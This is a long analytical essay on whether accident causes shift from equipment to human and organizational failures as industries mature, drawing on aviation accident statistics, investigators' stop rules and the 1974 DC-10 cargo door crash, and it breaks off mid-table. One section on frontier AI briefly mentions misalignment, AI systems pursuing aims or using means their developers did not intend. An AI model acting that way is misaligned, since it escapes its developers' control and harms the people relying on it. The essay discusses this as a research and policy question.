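# Do accident causes shift from technical to human and organizational failures as an industry matures, and where does frontier AI stand?

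## What is supposed to change as an industry matures?

According to a standard account in safety science, the study of how accidents happen in hazardous industries and how to prevent them, the main causes of accidents change as an industry matures. In this account, a young industry's machines fail in ways that engineers do not yet understand. Once engineers have made the machines reliable, operators' mistakes stand out as the main cause. After better training and controls have prevented many of those mistakes, failures of management and regulation remain. Textbooks and safety agencies describe the histories of steam engines, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way, and some researchers now ask where artificial intelligence fits in the sequence.

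One much-repeated version comes from a 1998 book chapter by the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden, who divided the scientific study of safety into three ages. According to the summary in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015), the first age ran from the nineteenth century to the Second World War and relied on purely technical remedies, such as safety valves against explosions and guards on machines. In the second, the age of human factors, specialists added the study of operators to their existing methods of risk analysis, and interest in this combination grew during the 1980s. The third age began in the 1990s, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. Specialists turned to management and to the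 shared attitudes and habits they called safety "culture" and "climate".

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes safety guidance for governments and airlines. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) describes four approaches to safety, each with its own period. The technical approach covers the early 1900s to the late 1960s, when safety work meant investigating and improving the aircraft and other equipment. Safety work expanded to include human factors from the early 1970s and organizational factors from the mid-1990s. The "total system" approach, in use since about 2000, also looks at the points where one organization's work meets another's.

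Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, also retold the three ages in a book that Darby (2014) reviewed for the Flight Safety Foundation in *Right Flight*. Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, adds a fourth, "holistic" age in *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, a short history for the organizations it licenses.

| Version | Technology | Human factors | Organization | Whole system |
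|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Hovden, as summarized by Waterson and colleagues | Nineteenth century to Second World War | Growing interest in the 1980s | From the 1990s | |
| Hollnagel, as reviewed by Darby | Late eighteenth century to 1979 | From 1979, for "barely a decade" | After Challenger and Chernobyl | |
| ARPANSA | 1750s to 1979 | From 1979 | After Challenger and Chernobyl | After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 |
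| ICAO (aviation only) | Early 1900s to late 1960s | From the early 1970s | From the mid-1990s | From about 2000 |

Some of the disagreement over dates is harmless, since ICAO is writing about aviation and the others about industry in general. But the dates raise a problem for the idea of maturing. If industries went through these stages as they aged, each would have its own dates. Yet Hollnagel and ARPANSA start the age of human factors in 1979 for all industries, because of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Railways were about 150 years old that year, and commercial nuclear power was a little over 20. A new idea can spread among specialists in every industry at about the same time, but it is much harder to see why the accidents themselves would all change at once.

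The dates in Hollnagel's chronology are also odd. Darby's summary lists the collision of two Boeing 747s on the runway at Tenerife among the events that ended the second age, but the collision happened in 1977, two years before the accident that is supposed to have started that age. Presumably specialists later reinterpreted the crash.

### Three claims in one story

The story combines claims about causes, attention and knowledge. The claim about causes is that accidents used to result mostly from faulty equipment and now result mostly from something else. The claim about attention is that safety specialists used to study equipment and later studied people and organizations. The claim about knowledge is that early accidents happened because nobody knew how to prevent them, while later ones happened because somebody neglected a known precaution. Any one of these claims could be true even if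 the other two were false.

Writers on the subject rarely separate causes, knowledge and attention. Hollnagel, quoted by Darby, covers all three in two sentences about the first age. He writes that the dominant threats "came from the technology" (causes), that people "had not learned how systematically to analyse and guard against the risks" (knowledge), and that the "main concern" was to find technical safeguards (attention). ARPANSA likewise goes straight from stating that most early accidents came from failing technology to describing the focus of safety management, and offers no figures for either.

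ICAO's text is mainly about attention. It does contain a causal claim for the earliest period, when the deficiencies that people identified were "initially related to technical factors and technological failures". From then on the subject of its sentences is effort: the "focus of safety endeavours" widened in the 1970s to include human factors, and in the mid-1990s safety "began to be viewed from a systemic perspective". The verbs are verbs of addition, too. Human factors joined technical ones without replacing them. The graph beside the text has safety performance on one axis and decades on the other, with no breakdown of accidents by cause. A reader who takes the four approaches as a finding about why aircraft crashed in each period is reading in something that ICAO mostly did not write. (Whether aviation's accident records show such a shift is a separate matter, and they put it in some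 doubt.)

The introduction to *Part Four: Organizations, Management, Culture, Safety*, the part of the 1998 book that opens with Hale and Hovden's chapter, has the same emphasis. It describes the move to organizational factors as a "change in focus" that came after specialists realized that accidents do not have simple causes. On that account, the causes may have been complicated all along.

The psychologist James Reason, whose work shaped much of the later literature, argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) that technology had reached a point where the greatest dangers came mainly from mistakes in the management of an organization, rather than from broken components or isolated operator errors. These mistakes build up unnoticed, sometimes for years, until a local event sets them off. Reason called them "latent failures", and he called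 the errors of pilots, train drivers and control-room staff, which have immediate effects, "active failures". At Zeebrugge, the active failure was that the crew sailed with the bow doors open, and the latent failures included a shortage of staff and pressure from management to keep a tight schedule.

Reason supported this with figures from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to deficient design and 7% to deficient manufacturing; the rest were external or unknown. According to Reason, operators had initiated only about 8% of all the causes, and most of the others originated in maintenance or management decisions. This is decent evidence that front-line staff were not the main problem in American nuclear plants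 in those two years. It cannot show a shift, because there is no earlier period to compare it with. It also doesn't show that equipment had stopped mattering. Reason described 92% of the causes as man-made, but that figure includes the 40% attributed to deficient design and manufacturing.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputes the claim about attention. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Hollnagel's history mixes up two fields: workplace safety, which tries to prevent injuries to workers and has often blamed them when they are hurt, and the safety engineering of products and complex systems. The two fields separated around the 1930s, and she argues that the engineers never worked the way Hollnagel describes. Some of her evidence of attention to human error comes from well inside the supposed technical age, decades earlier than his history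 implies. In 1915 the engineer Carl Hansen wrote that forgetfulness "is not a crime deserving of capital punishment" and told designers to build machines that would not run until the operator had taken the necessary safety step. Leveson's paper is a polemic for her own approach, and a few far-sighted engineers do not show what the average factory did. Still, her examples show that the boundaries between the ages are not sharp.

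### Where a cause lies, and whether anyone knew the remedy

Testing the three claims separately requires distinct terms. A **technical failure** is an accident cause in the design, materials or behaviour of the equipment. **Human error** is a cause in the action or omission of a person who operates or maintains the equipment. An **organizational factor** is a cause in management, staffing, incentives, safety culture or regulation. This definition of human error is narrower than Reason's "human failures", which include the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. His statement that human failures dominated the disasters of the 1980s therefore covers much that counts here as organizational, and some that counts as technical.

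These terms describe where a cause lay. Two more are needed to describe whether anyone at the time could have prevented the accident. A **knowledge gap** is a failure that nobody could have prevented with the knowledge of the time. An **adoption failure** is a failure in which the people responsible did not apply a known and available precaution.

A technical failure can also be an adoption failure, although the standard story more or less pairs technical failures with knowledge gaps and organizational factors with adoption failures. Suppose that a printing press with no guard crushes a worker's hand in an American factory in 1895. This is a technical failure because the danger lay in the design of the press, but it is also an adoption failure because the remedy was already known. Leveson notes that the US Patent Office granted its first patent for a machine safety device in 1868, for a guard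 on a bottle-filling machine, and that patents for printing-press guards soon followed.

Leveson's legal history also suggests why factory owners left such guards off. Under American common law, an employer owed an injured worker nothing if that worker or a fellow worker had contributed to the accident at all, or if the injured worker had known of the hazard when taking the job. Managers put serious effort into prevention once state laws, beginning with Wisconsin's in 1911, made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, even though those laws added nothing to what engineers knew about guards.

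An accident caused by a person's action can also result from a knowledge gap. An operator can follow the best procedure available and cause an accident, because nobody has yet discovered that the procedure is dangerous. Accident statistics sorted into technical, human and organizational causes therefore cannot settle the claim about knowledge, however good they are. Settling it requires examining what people knew before each accident.

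### Cause share and accident rate

The claim about causes has its own arithmetical problem. Histories of safety usually report a **cause share**, the percentage of accidents that investigators assign to one type of cause. Shares add up to 100%, at least where each accident gets a single cause, so when one falls, another has to rise. The **accident rate** is the number of accidents per unit of activity, such as per million flights, and the rate for one type of cause can fall without the rate for another rising.

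An imaginary airline industry starts with ten accidents per million flights, seven caused by equipment and three by human error. Decades later, the rate has fallen to one per million.

| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failures per million flights | 7 | 0.2 | down 97% |
| Human errors per million flights | 3 | 0.8 | down 73% |
| All accidents per million flights | 10 | 1 | down 90% |
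| Human share of accidents | 30% | 80% | up 50 points |

The rate of accidents from human error has fallen by almost three-quarters. Their share of all accidents has risen from 30% to 80% only because accidents from technical failures fell even faster.

The human share would also reach 80% in a much worse history, in which accidents from technical failures fell from 7 to 0.75 per million flights while those from human error stayed at 3. Raw counts can mislead too. If traffic in the table's industry grew from one million flights a year to ten million, accidents from human error would rise from three to eight a year, even though each flight had become safer.

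*Accident Prevention*, in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, attributes the rising share of human error to more reliable machinery, and adds that the absolute number of accidents falls at the same time. So when *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Weigmann, 2000) reports human error in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, that percentage alone doesn't show whether people were making more mistakes than before or fewer. The percentage also depends on how investigators choose among several contributing causes, and their habits can change. *Safer Systems* reports that since the 1980s accidents have increasingly been "explained by invoking the human factor".

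### Why the place of frontier AI is in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, which write text and software and increasingly carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. People disagree about where frontier AI stands on the path from technical to organizational failure, largely because they use the answer to argue about what to do next. If the worst failures come from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably, then those failures are knowledge gaps. They support the case for research, since even a very well-run company cannot apply a remedy that does not exist. If AI developers are mostly repeating mistakes that other industries made long ago,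 better practice could prevent much of the harm without any scientific advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leans towards this second view. It applies a list of organizational errors from past disasters to the development of AI and calls them "unlearned lessons". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already criticized work on AI safety for concentrating on the internal technical parts of AI systems, and cited research by Raji and Dobbe for the claim that such parts alone cannot explain AI accidents. Both papers make arguments about where the causes lie, but the case for better practice also requires evidence that effective precautions were known and available when the failures happened.

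## Do aviation's accident records show the shift?

The best-known version of the claim that accident causes shift comes from aviation. In this version, mechanical failure caused 80% of accidents and human error 20% in the early days of flying, and today the figures are reversed. *Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA)* (Escobar, 2001), an article about aircraft maintenance, repeats the claim without naming a source, a dataset or the decade in which the early days ended. The origin of the figures is obscure, and because they reverse so neatly, they look more like a teaching device than a research finding.

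The claim often appears with a graph in which a line for human causes rises while a line for machine causes falls. *Crew Resource Management* (Driskell and Adams, 1992), a handbook on cockpit teamwork for the US Federal Aviation Administration, credited the graph to a 1984 ICAO publication. The time axis has no dates and the vertical axis has no numbers, so the graph illustrates the claim without supporting it. *Accident Rates* (Albright, 2015), a commentary on a website for pilots, objected that the pilots' share had grown only because mechanical accidents had fallen faster, as in the imaginary airline industry described earlier. The arithmetic is fair, but the objection assumes that the share grew, and the accident records give little evidence that it did.

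### Pilots took the blame early

The earliest figure that contradicts the popular statement is no better sourced. Ridgway and Robinson's *Error prone?* says that the Royal Flying Corps, the British army's air service in the First World War, concluded that 90% of deaths among its pilots resulted from "their own deficiencies", but it cites no document. It is unclear whether the 90% refers to accidents or to all deaths, including those in combat. A contributor to an online discussion, *RFC/RNAS/RAF training deaths 100 years on*, searched a database of 9,350 deaths in the British and Commonwealth air services and counted 2,840 in flying accidents, about 30%. This is only a rough check, because the database includes mechanics and other people who were not pilots. But if the 90% covers all pilot deaths, it probably attributes many combat deaths to the pilots' own deficiencies. The figure deserves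 little weight until somebody finds the original source.

American evidence is better from about 1928. That February, the officials in charge of aviation at the War, Navy and Commerce departments asked for a common method of analysing accidents, and a special committee set one out in *Aircraft Accidents*, a report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body. Two years later the writer Charles Murphy consulted aeronautical engineers and published estimates in *Harper's Magazine*. *Growing Safer*, an article in New Zealand's *Evening Post* of May 1930, summarized them. Murphy attributed about 20% of accidents to structural or engine failure, 11% to weather, poor visibility and darkness, and at least 50% to careless or incompetent flying.

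Murphy did not think this excused the designers. Of the 1,132 airplane accidents in the United States in 1928, well over 800 involved spins, stalls, take-offs or landings. A stall happens when the wing no longer produces enough lift, and the aircraft of the time stalled at fairly high speeds. Murphy argued that an airplane needed rebuilding if it was unsafe for an average pilot using normal judgment. An investigator who agreed could have reclassified many of these accidents from human error to technical failure without learning anything new about them.

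*Airplane Accidents*, an undated American newspaper item, reports similar shares from a larger count of 2,994 accidents over three years. The yearly average is close to the total for 1928, which suggests a date around 1930. Pilot error caused about 57% of the accidents, structural failure a little over 9% and engine failure 17%. Equipment therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the accidents almost four decades before ICAO's technical period ended.

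These figures mix airlines with stunt flying, private trips and flying lessons, where many of the pilots were beginners. Airlines are the better test of the claim that machines used to be the main problem, because their pilots were professionals. American airlines' accident rate per mile fell by almost half in about two years. *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) gives one accident per 368,185 miles for the first half of 1932, and Time (1935) gives one per just over 500,000 miles for 1933 and one per nearly 700,000 for 1934.

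### The airline accidents of 1934 to 1938

The most detailed early record is a confidential note by four members of the Air Transport Section of the Bureau of Air Commerce, which then regulated American civil aviation. *Preliminary Analysis of Accidents in Scheduled Air Commerce* (Humphreys, Edgerton and colleagues, 1938) reviewed 112 accidents on scheduled flights within the continental United States between January 1934 and February 1938. Accident boards had already investigated these accidents, but the four members re-examined them to find the underlying causes as well as the direct ones. They stated that the conclusions were their own and not necessarily the Bureau's. They left out test flights, ferry flights and many minor accidents that injured nobody and did little damage.

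They assigned each accident one direct cause. Their tables separate the 28 fatal accidents, in which 177 people died, from the 34 that killed nobody but could have been serious and from the 50 minor ones.

| Direct cause | Fatal | Potentially serious | Minor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 22 | 20 | 22 | 64 |
| Maintenance crews | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Aircraft | 3 | 8 | 24 | 35 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
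| Total | 28 | 34 | 50 | 112 |

Pilots caused 57% of all the accidents and aircraft failures caused 31%, but the shares depend heavily on severity. Pilots caused 79% of the fatal accidents and aircraft failures 11%, while aircraft failures caused slightly more of the minor accidents than pilots did. Most of the aircraft failures were in engines and propellers (21) or landing gear and brakes (8), and pilots could often land a damaged aircraft without anyone being killed. The three fatal aircraft failures were a broken propeller, a badly designed aileron and a structural design that let parts of the tail shake loose in flight.

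So a statistic about "accidents" can favour either side depending on how many minor ones it includes. Woodward (1938), in *Aviation Insurance*, quoted figures from the Bureau, which attributed only 18.2% of 50 airline accidents in 1937 to pilots and 25.4% to weather, the largest cause. Humphreys and colleagues included just 19 accidents from that year, so the Bureau's list must have contained many that they considered too minor. The two counts also classified weather differently. Bad weather prevailed in 21 of the 28 fatal accidents in their 1938 study, but its table of direct causes has no column for weather, and an accident in which a pilot flew into a storm would presumably be attributed to the pilot. The Bureau may also have divided single accidents among several causes, because 18.2% of 50 is not a whole number.

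The difference between the two counts makes the 57% figure a less reliable measure of all airline accidents. It casts much less doubt on the finding about fatal accidents, because the omitted accidents were all minor. Even if weather actually caused half of the 22 fatal accidents attributed to pilots, pilots would still have caused nearly four times as many as aircraft did.

Outside the airlines, a larger share of accidents was attributed to pilots. Woodward puts that share at 55.3% for 1,075 accidents in all other flying in the second half of 1937. Time's *Airsumptions* reported that the magazine *Air Facts* had counted 109 fatal private-flying accidents in the first nine months of 1938, 81.7% of them due directly to a pilot's mistake or faulty judgment.

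Humphreys and colleagues concluded that aircraft had developed so rapidly in the preceding few years that crews had found it "exceedingly difficult" to adjust and had sometimes been unable to. They did not conclude that airlines had hired bad pilots. The captains in the accidents averaged about 6,200 hours of flying, against 6,710 for all airline captains, a gap they thought too small to matter. To show what the job had become, they printed an airline pilot's list of 87 duties besides handling the aircraft. The crew had to work several radios, calculate wind and fuel, copy engine readings into a log and balance the post office's forms before each stop, and on some airlines the co-pilot also served the meals.

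Their explanation is hard to fit into a history in which engineers first fix the machines and then turn to the people. In their account, the improvement of the machines was itself making pilots' errors more likely. The new airliners flew faster and carried more, but they demanded more skill and seemed to handle less well in bad weather. (The authors' other explanations have aged less well. They believed that "emotional instability" was the foremost cause of pilots' mistakes, and recommended that airlines study their crews' social lives.)

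They also found that newer aircraft had more accidents. Sixteen of the 112 accidents involved aircraft no more than five months old, more than in any other five-month age group, and nine of the 28 fatal accidents involved aircraft less than a year old. They took this as some support for people in the industry who trusted older aircraft, whose problems crews and mechanics had mostly learned to handle, and they recommended longer tests before a new aircraft entered service. However, their table doesn't give the number of aircraft of each age in use, or how much they flew. Some airlines were retiring aircraft early, so young aircraft may have done much of the flying. The accident counts are a reasonable basis for suspecting new designs, but they don't establish that new designs were more dangerous.

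Parts of the study describe what safety specialists would now call organizational factors. Dispatchers, the airline staff who cleared flights to leave, had contributed to at least 20 accidents through poor judgment, and in the study's view some of them had put the airline's costs ahead of safety. Pilots complained of pressure to fly in doubtful conditions so that an aircraft would be well placed for its next trip. Mechanics made mistakes because stops were too short. Two accidents on one route might not have happened if somebody had not shut down the teletype service that carried weather reports, presumably to save money. None of this appears in the study's table of direct causes. The study charged no accident to a dispatcher, on the ground that a dispatcher could not overrule a pilot who refused to fly.

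By Woodward's figures, 51 of the nearly 1.27 million passengers carried in 1937 died, or about 40 per million. Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) reported that only nine died in 1939, although travel had grown by an estimated 40% over 1938. Totals this small vary a lot from year to year, and a single bad crash could have undone the improvement.

### Jets and a nearly constant share

Commercial jets have a much longer record, which Boeing has kept since 1959. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992) used Boeing's figures for hull losses, which are accidents that destroy the aircraft or damage it beyond economical repair. Weener was a chief engineer at Boeing, which had an obvious interest in who was blamed, but he took the causes from the official investigators. They attributed 70 to 77% of hull losses to the flight crew, a share that "remained fairly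 constant throughout the 30-year period".

The handbook by Driskell and Adams gives Boeing's counts for a broader set of accidents, one page after the ICAO graph. Crews were the primary cause of 493 of the 756 accidents with a known cause between 1959 and 1990, and of 125 of the 207 in the last ten years of that period, which leaves 368 of 549 for the earlier years. The crews' share therefore fell from 67% before 1981 to 60% afterwards, and the airplane's share fell from 17% to 15%, while the combined share for airports, air traffic control, maintenance, weather and miscellaneous causes grew. Driskell and Adams wrote that accidents attributed to human weaknesses had increased as those related to equipment decreased, but their table does not show this shift for jets.

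Meanwhile flying became far safer. The accident rate dropped sharply in the 1960s, and according to Weener hull losses then settled at about 1.5 per million flights from the mid-1970s to 1990. If the crews' share of accidents stayed roughly constant during the decline, the rate of accidents caused by crews must have fallen about as fast as the rest. Better equipment was one reason. American airliners flew into the ground several times a year until 1975, when regulators ordered airlines to install a device that warns the crew of approaching terrain. Such accidents, which investigators commonly blamed on the crew, then fell to zero for some years.

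Weener warned against reading too much into a single primary cause. The crew has the last chance to prevent an accident, and investigators usually name it as the primary cause when they judge that it should have done so, even if bad maintenance or poor air traffic control came first.

A private database covers a longer period and includes propeller aircraft. *Causes of Fatal Accidents by Decade*, on PlaneCrashInfo.com, classifies 1,085 accidents from 1950 to June 2019 that killed at least two people on aircraft able to carry 19 or more passengers. It excludes military and private aircraft. It lists only the primary or initiating cause of each accident and gives no method for choosing that cause when there were several.

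| Decade | Accidents with a known cause | Pilot error | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 165 | 82 (50%) | 43 (26%) |
| 1960s | 226 | 119 (53%) | 62 (27%) |
| 1970s | 230 | 112 (49%) | 45 (20%) |
| 1980s | 161 | 67 (42%) | 36 (22%) |
| 1990s | 157 | 77 (49%) | 35 (22%) |
| 2000s | 97 | 48 (49%) | 22 (23%) |
| 2010s | 49 | 28 (57%) | 10 (20%) |

Mechanical causes account for 27% of the accidents before 1970 and 21% of those since, a small decline that may be real. Pilot error's share also fell, from 51 to 48%, while the shares of sabotage and "other" causes grew. Between the first and last rows, pilot error rises from 50 to 57% and mechanical causes fall from 26 to 20%, but figures for single decades are less steady than the grouped ones. The last row contains only 49 accidents, and four fewer pilot errors would have brought that share below 50%.

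Accident counts changed much more than the shares of accidents by cause. Mechanical accidents fell from 62 in the 1960s to 10 in the 2010s, and pilot-error accidents fell from 119 to 28. The database has no flight counts from which to calculate rates, but air traffic grew enormously over the same period, so both kinds of accident became far rarer per flight.

### When the pilots' share fell

In one careful study, the share of mishaps involving pilot error fell. Susan Baker and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University analysed 558 mishaps on US airlines from 1983 to 2002 and found that pilot error contributed to 180 of them (32%). Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff* (2008) reports that mishaps involving pilot error fell from 14.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–1987 to 8.5 in 1998–2002, a drop of 40%. The overall mishap rate stayed about the same, so the share involving pilot error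 also fell by about 40%.

The largest improvements were in the skills that airlines had been working on. Mishaps caused by flawed decisions fell from 6.2 to 1.8 per 10 million flights, those caused by poor crew interaction from 2.8 to 0.9, and those caused by mishandling wind or runway conditions from 2.5 to 0.54. Baker's team credited better training and crew communication, along with technology that gave pilots better information about their position and the weather. The data alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

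Other mishaps offset the decline in pilot error. According to *Pilot error declines as factor in airline mishaps* (2007), a summary from Johns Hopkins, the rate for aircraft that were standing still or being pushed back from the gate rose from 2.5 to 6 per 10 million flights. Some of the increase came from errors by ground crews and air traffic controllers. A mishap at the gate is much less likely to kill people than a crash on landing, which probably also explains why the pilots' share is so much lower in these data than in Boeing's hull losses. Severity had the same effect in the 1938 study. However, the National Academies found no significant difference in causes between hull losses, fatal accidents and all accidents in a report on how the US government certifies aircraft. The 1938 airline data and the mishaps at the gate suggest that this holds only if the events counted are not too minor.

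The newest figures cover accident rates more than causes. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous ten years, while departures rose by 22%. In 2025 there were six hull losses in 33.1 million departures, or about 0.2 per million, compared with Weener's 1.5. Boeing left out the crash of Air India Flight 171 because its cause was still undetermined, but including it hardly changes the rate.

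Boeing now sorts fatal accidents by type of event instead of by who or what was to blame. System or component failure was the main category in 5 of the 31 fatal accidents of 2016–2025, or 16%. Because of the change in sorting, this figure isn't comparable to the 15% that Boeing's older table assigned to the airplane in the 1980s. Six other accidents are classed as loss of control in flight, which can result from a pilot's mistake, a broken part or both.

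### What survives the differences in definition

Different definitions can change these figures greatly. For 1937, the Bureau attributed 18% of airline accidents to pilots, but 55% of accidents in other flying in the second half of the year. A ten-point difference between a newspaper's summary from 1930 and a database from 2019 is therefore meaningless. Comparisons within one series are safer, because the compilers at least tried to apply the same rules throughout. None of the three series, Boeing's figures to 1990, PlaneCrashInfo's seven decades and Baker's 20 years, shows a sustained rise in the pilots' share.

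Comparisons between series can still test a claim as strong as the popular one. If machines once caused 80% of accidents, their share had already fallen to about 20% by the time Murphy wrote in 1930. None of these counts from then on attributes most accidents to equipment, and the highest share is 48%, for the minor accidents in the 1938 study. A modest decline, from perhaps 30% to 20%, is quite possible, and the PlaneCrashInfo figures are weak evidence of one. But there can't have been a reversal within the past 90 years unless investigators in the 1930s were counting as pilot error what their successors would have called bad design, as Murphy's complaint about stalling suggests some of them were.

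None of the series has a separate category for management, so they cannot show whether organizational factors have become more important. The overworked crews and cost-conscious dispatchers of the 1930s show that such factors were present about 60 years before ICAO's start date for its organizational approach.

The Royal Flying Corps's 90% is undocumented, so it is little help for the years before about 1928, and neither ICAO nor Escobar gives figures for them. Frail aircraft with unreliable engines may have killed most of the first aviators, as ICAO's history of the early 1900s roughly assumes. But those aviators were also beginners with nobody experienced to teach them, so it is about as plausible that their own mistakes caused most of the deaths. Even if technical failures did dominate then, that period lasted at most about 25 years, from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903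 to the American figures of the late 1920s, while ICAO's technical period lasts more than 60.

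## Did the causes change, or the way investigators assign them?

In 1928, a NACA committee gave American officials a common way of classifying aircraft accidents. The committee called its main division, between personnel and "matériel", "more or less arbitrary", because behind every defective part is somebody who designed, built, inspected or maintained it badly. It counted mistakes by the people who operated the aircraft, such as pilots, navigators and ground crews, as failures of personnel, and mistakes by mechanics and designers as failures of matériel. The committee divided them this way to draw attention to faulty equipment, even where a person was ultimately responsible.

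Finer points of definition also affected how investigators classified accidents. Weather counted as a cause only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen and avoided it, so flying into a predictable storm was pilot error. Investigators classed an aircraft's inability to recover from a spin as "handling qualities", a matériel cause, but a pilot's failure to sense an approaching stall as "poor technique". Murphy's complaint about aircraft that stalled too easily was in effect an argument over which of these two categories applied.

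When an accident had several causes, the scorer assigned each a percentage. The committee gave an invented example. A seaplane's engine stops at 200 feet because a cracked gear in the ignition system has broken. The pilot starts to land in the open sea, but at 100 feet he changes his mind and turns towards a bay. He holds the nose too high, stalls and spins into the land, and his passenger dies. The committee attributed 75% of this accident to the pilot (40% for poor technique and 35% for an error of judgment) and 25% to the engine, reasoning that the pilot had wasted two chances to land safely.

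But the crack was visible, so a careful factory inspector could have prevented the accident just as surely as the pilot could. An engine specialist might have reversed the percentages, and no measurement would have shown which version was right, because the percentages were the committee's judgment of how much responsibility each party bore.

Critics soon objected that different scorers would assign different weights. Holloway and Johnson, in *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, describe the committee's reply, published in 1930. Each member had scored the same six accidents independently, and the differences from the average were "remarkably small". This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the members had designed it together over 16 meetings and people can apply even an arbitrary rule consistently. The War, Navy and Commerce departments adopted the method,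 which probably explains why the Bureau of Air Commerce's share for pilots in 1937 did not come to a whole number of accidents. Accident investigators have since largely abandoned the percentages, though courts still use them to divide liability.

### Where the search stops

Investigators could trace the causes of any accident back indefinitely, so they need a **stop rule**, a stated or unstated criterion for when to stop. The term comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error, who discussed it in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). In his account, investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of fault that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to cure. Searches tend to end at the operator because the reasons for a person's actions are difficult to reconstruct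 afterwards, which makes it hard to trace causes further back, and because more training is always available as a cure.

The NACA committee's line was a written stop rule, and the committee saw the rule's limits. It noted that statistics of causes "merely show" that pilots' errors were responsible for more than half of all accidents, which made remedies hard to devise. Sorting the same accidents by what had happened was more helpful. Tail spins were by far the most common kind of fatal accident, and designers could make aircraft less likely to spin.

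In 2009, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel proposed a related idea, "what you look for is what you find", after comparing eight manuals for accident investigators. Any such manual contains assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and they argued that the causes investigators report will reflect those assumptions.

The 1928 form, for example, gave scorers a list of underlying causes for accidents they had charged to a pilot. All of the specific causes were facts about the pilot, such as inexperience, illness or a poor reaction. Fatigue was classed as a temporary "disease or defect", and the form had no place to record that an airline had scheduled the pilot for too many hours. A historian who used only these forms would conclude, without evidence, that airline management hardly ever contributed to pilots' errors.

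### One cargo door, three causes

On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10, a wide-body jet built by McDonnell Douglas, lost its rear cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the pressure in the cabin above collapsed the floor, cutting control cables that ran beneath it. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. An account of the accident published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contains enough evidence to support three different conclusions about its cause.

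The first verdict is a design defect. The latches had not closed fully because the shaft that drove them had extended 277.5 millimetres instead of 297. It was still possible to push the locking handle home and close a small vent door, which should have stayed open to keep the aircraft from pressurizing until the cargo door was locked. The cockpit warning light also went out. The French commission of inquiry concluded that the mechanism's design had made the incorrect latching possible. It also criticized the designers for running all the flight control cables under a floor with inadequate pressure vents.

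Human error is just as easy to find. The door had a small window for checking that the lock pins were in place, and nobody looked through it before the flight. Somebody had also adjusted the pins and the warning switch incorrectly. But the handle had moved without unusual force, and nothing had seemed abnormal to the ground handler who closed the door. The commission also conceded that the window was too small to inspect the pins through easily.

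An investigator who traces the causes further back reaches the manufacturer and the regulator. On 12 June 1972 the same kind of door had come off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed, but the crew landed the plane and all 67 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recommended changes to the lock and protection for the floor. The FAA wrote a directive to correct the door but did not issue it. Instead, it accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to send airlines service bulletins, and did not make the changes compulsory.

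One of the bulletins called for a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle shut. McDonnell Douglas's records listed the plate as fitted to the Turkish aircraft, but it was missing. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* says the manufacturer finished building the aircraft three months after issuing the bulletins and delivered it three months later, which left plenty of time to fit the plate. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, wrote 50 years later that corrective measures could have prevented the crash.

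All three verdicts are correct, but a table with one cause per accident can record only one of them. A scorer using the 1928 form could have attributed the crash to the ground crew and matériel in almost any proportion, but could not have attributed any of it to a regulator.

The question of knowledge has a much steadier answer. After Windsor, the people responsible knew about the danger and had precautions available, so the crash was an adoption failure whether its cause lay in the latch, the handler or the FAA. (The commission thought the modified lock inadequate even when an airline installed it completely. But the NTSB had also asked for protection against a collapsing floor, and nobody had provided it.)

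### Two analysts and the same reports

Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, measured how much such choices matter. For *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, they analyzed 27 reports on serious accidents and some near misses, published by Canada's Transportation Safety Board from 1996 to 2002. Working alone, each man split the official findings into separate causes and devised his own categories for them. The two then compared results and agreed on common terms where they could.

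The Canadian board lists causes and contributing factors together without distinguishing them, so each analyst had to separate them himself. The last human error row below adds the two together, which Johnson and Holloway did not do in that paper.

| | Analyst J | Analyst M |
|---|---|---|
| Human error, share of causes | 31 of 53 (58%) | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| Human error, share of contributing factors | 8 of 35 (23%) | 19 of 71 (27%) |
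| Human error, share of both together | 39 of 88 (44%) | 52 of 115 (45%) |
| Company management, share of causes | 1 of 53 (2%) | 0 of 44 (0%) |
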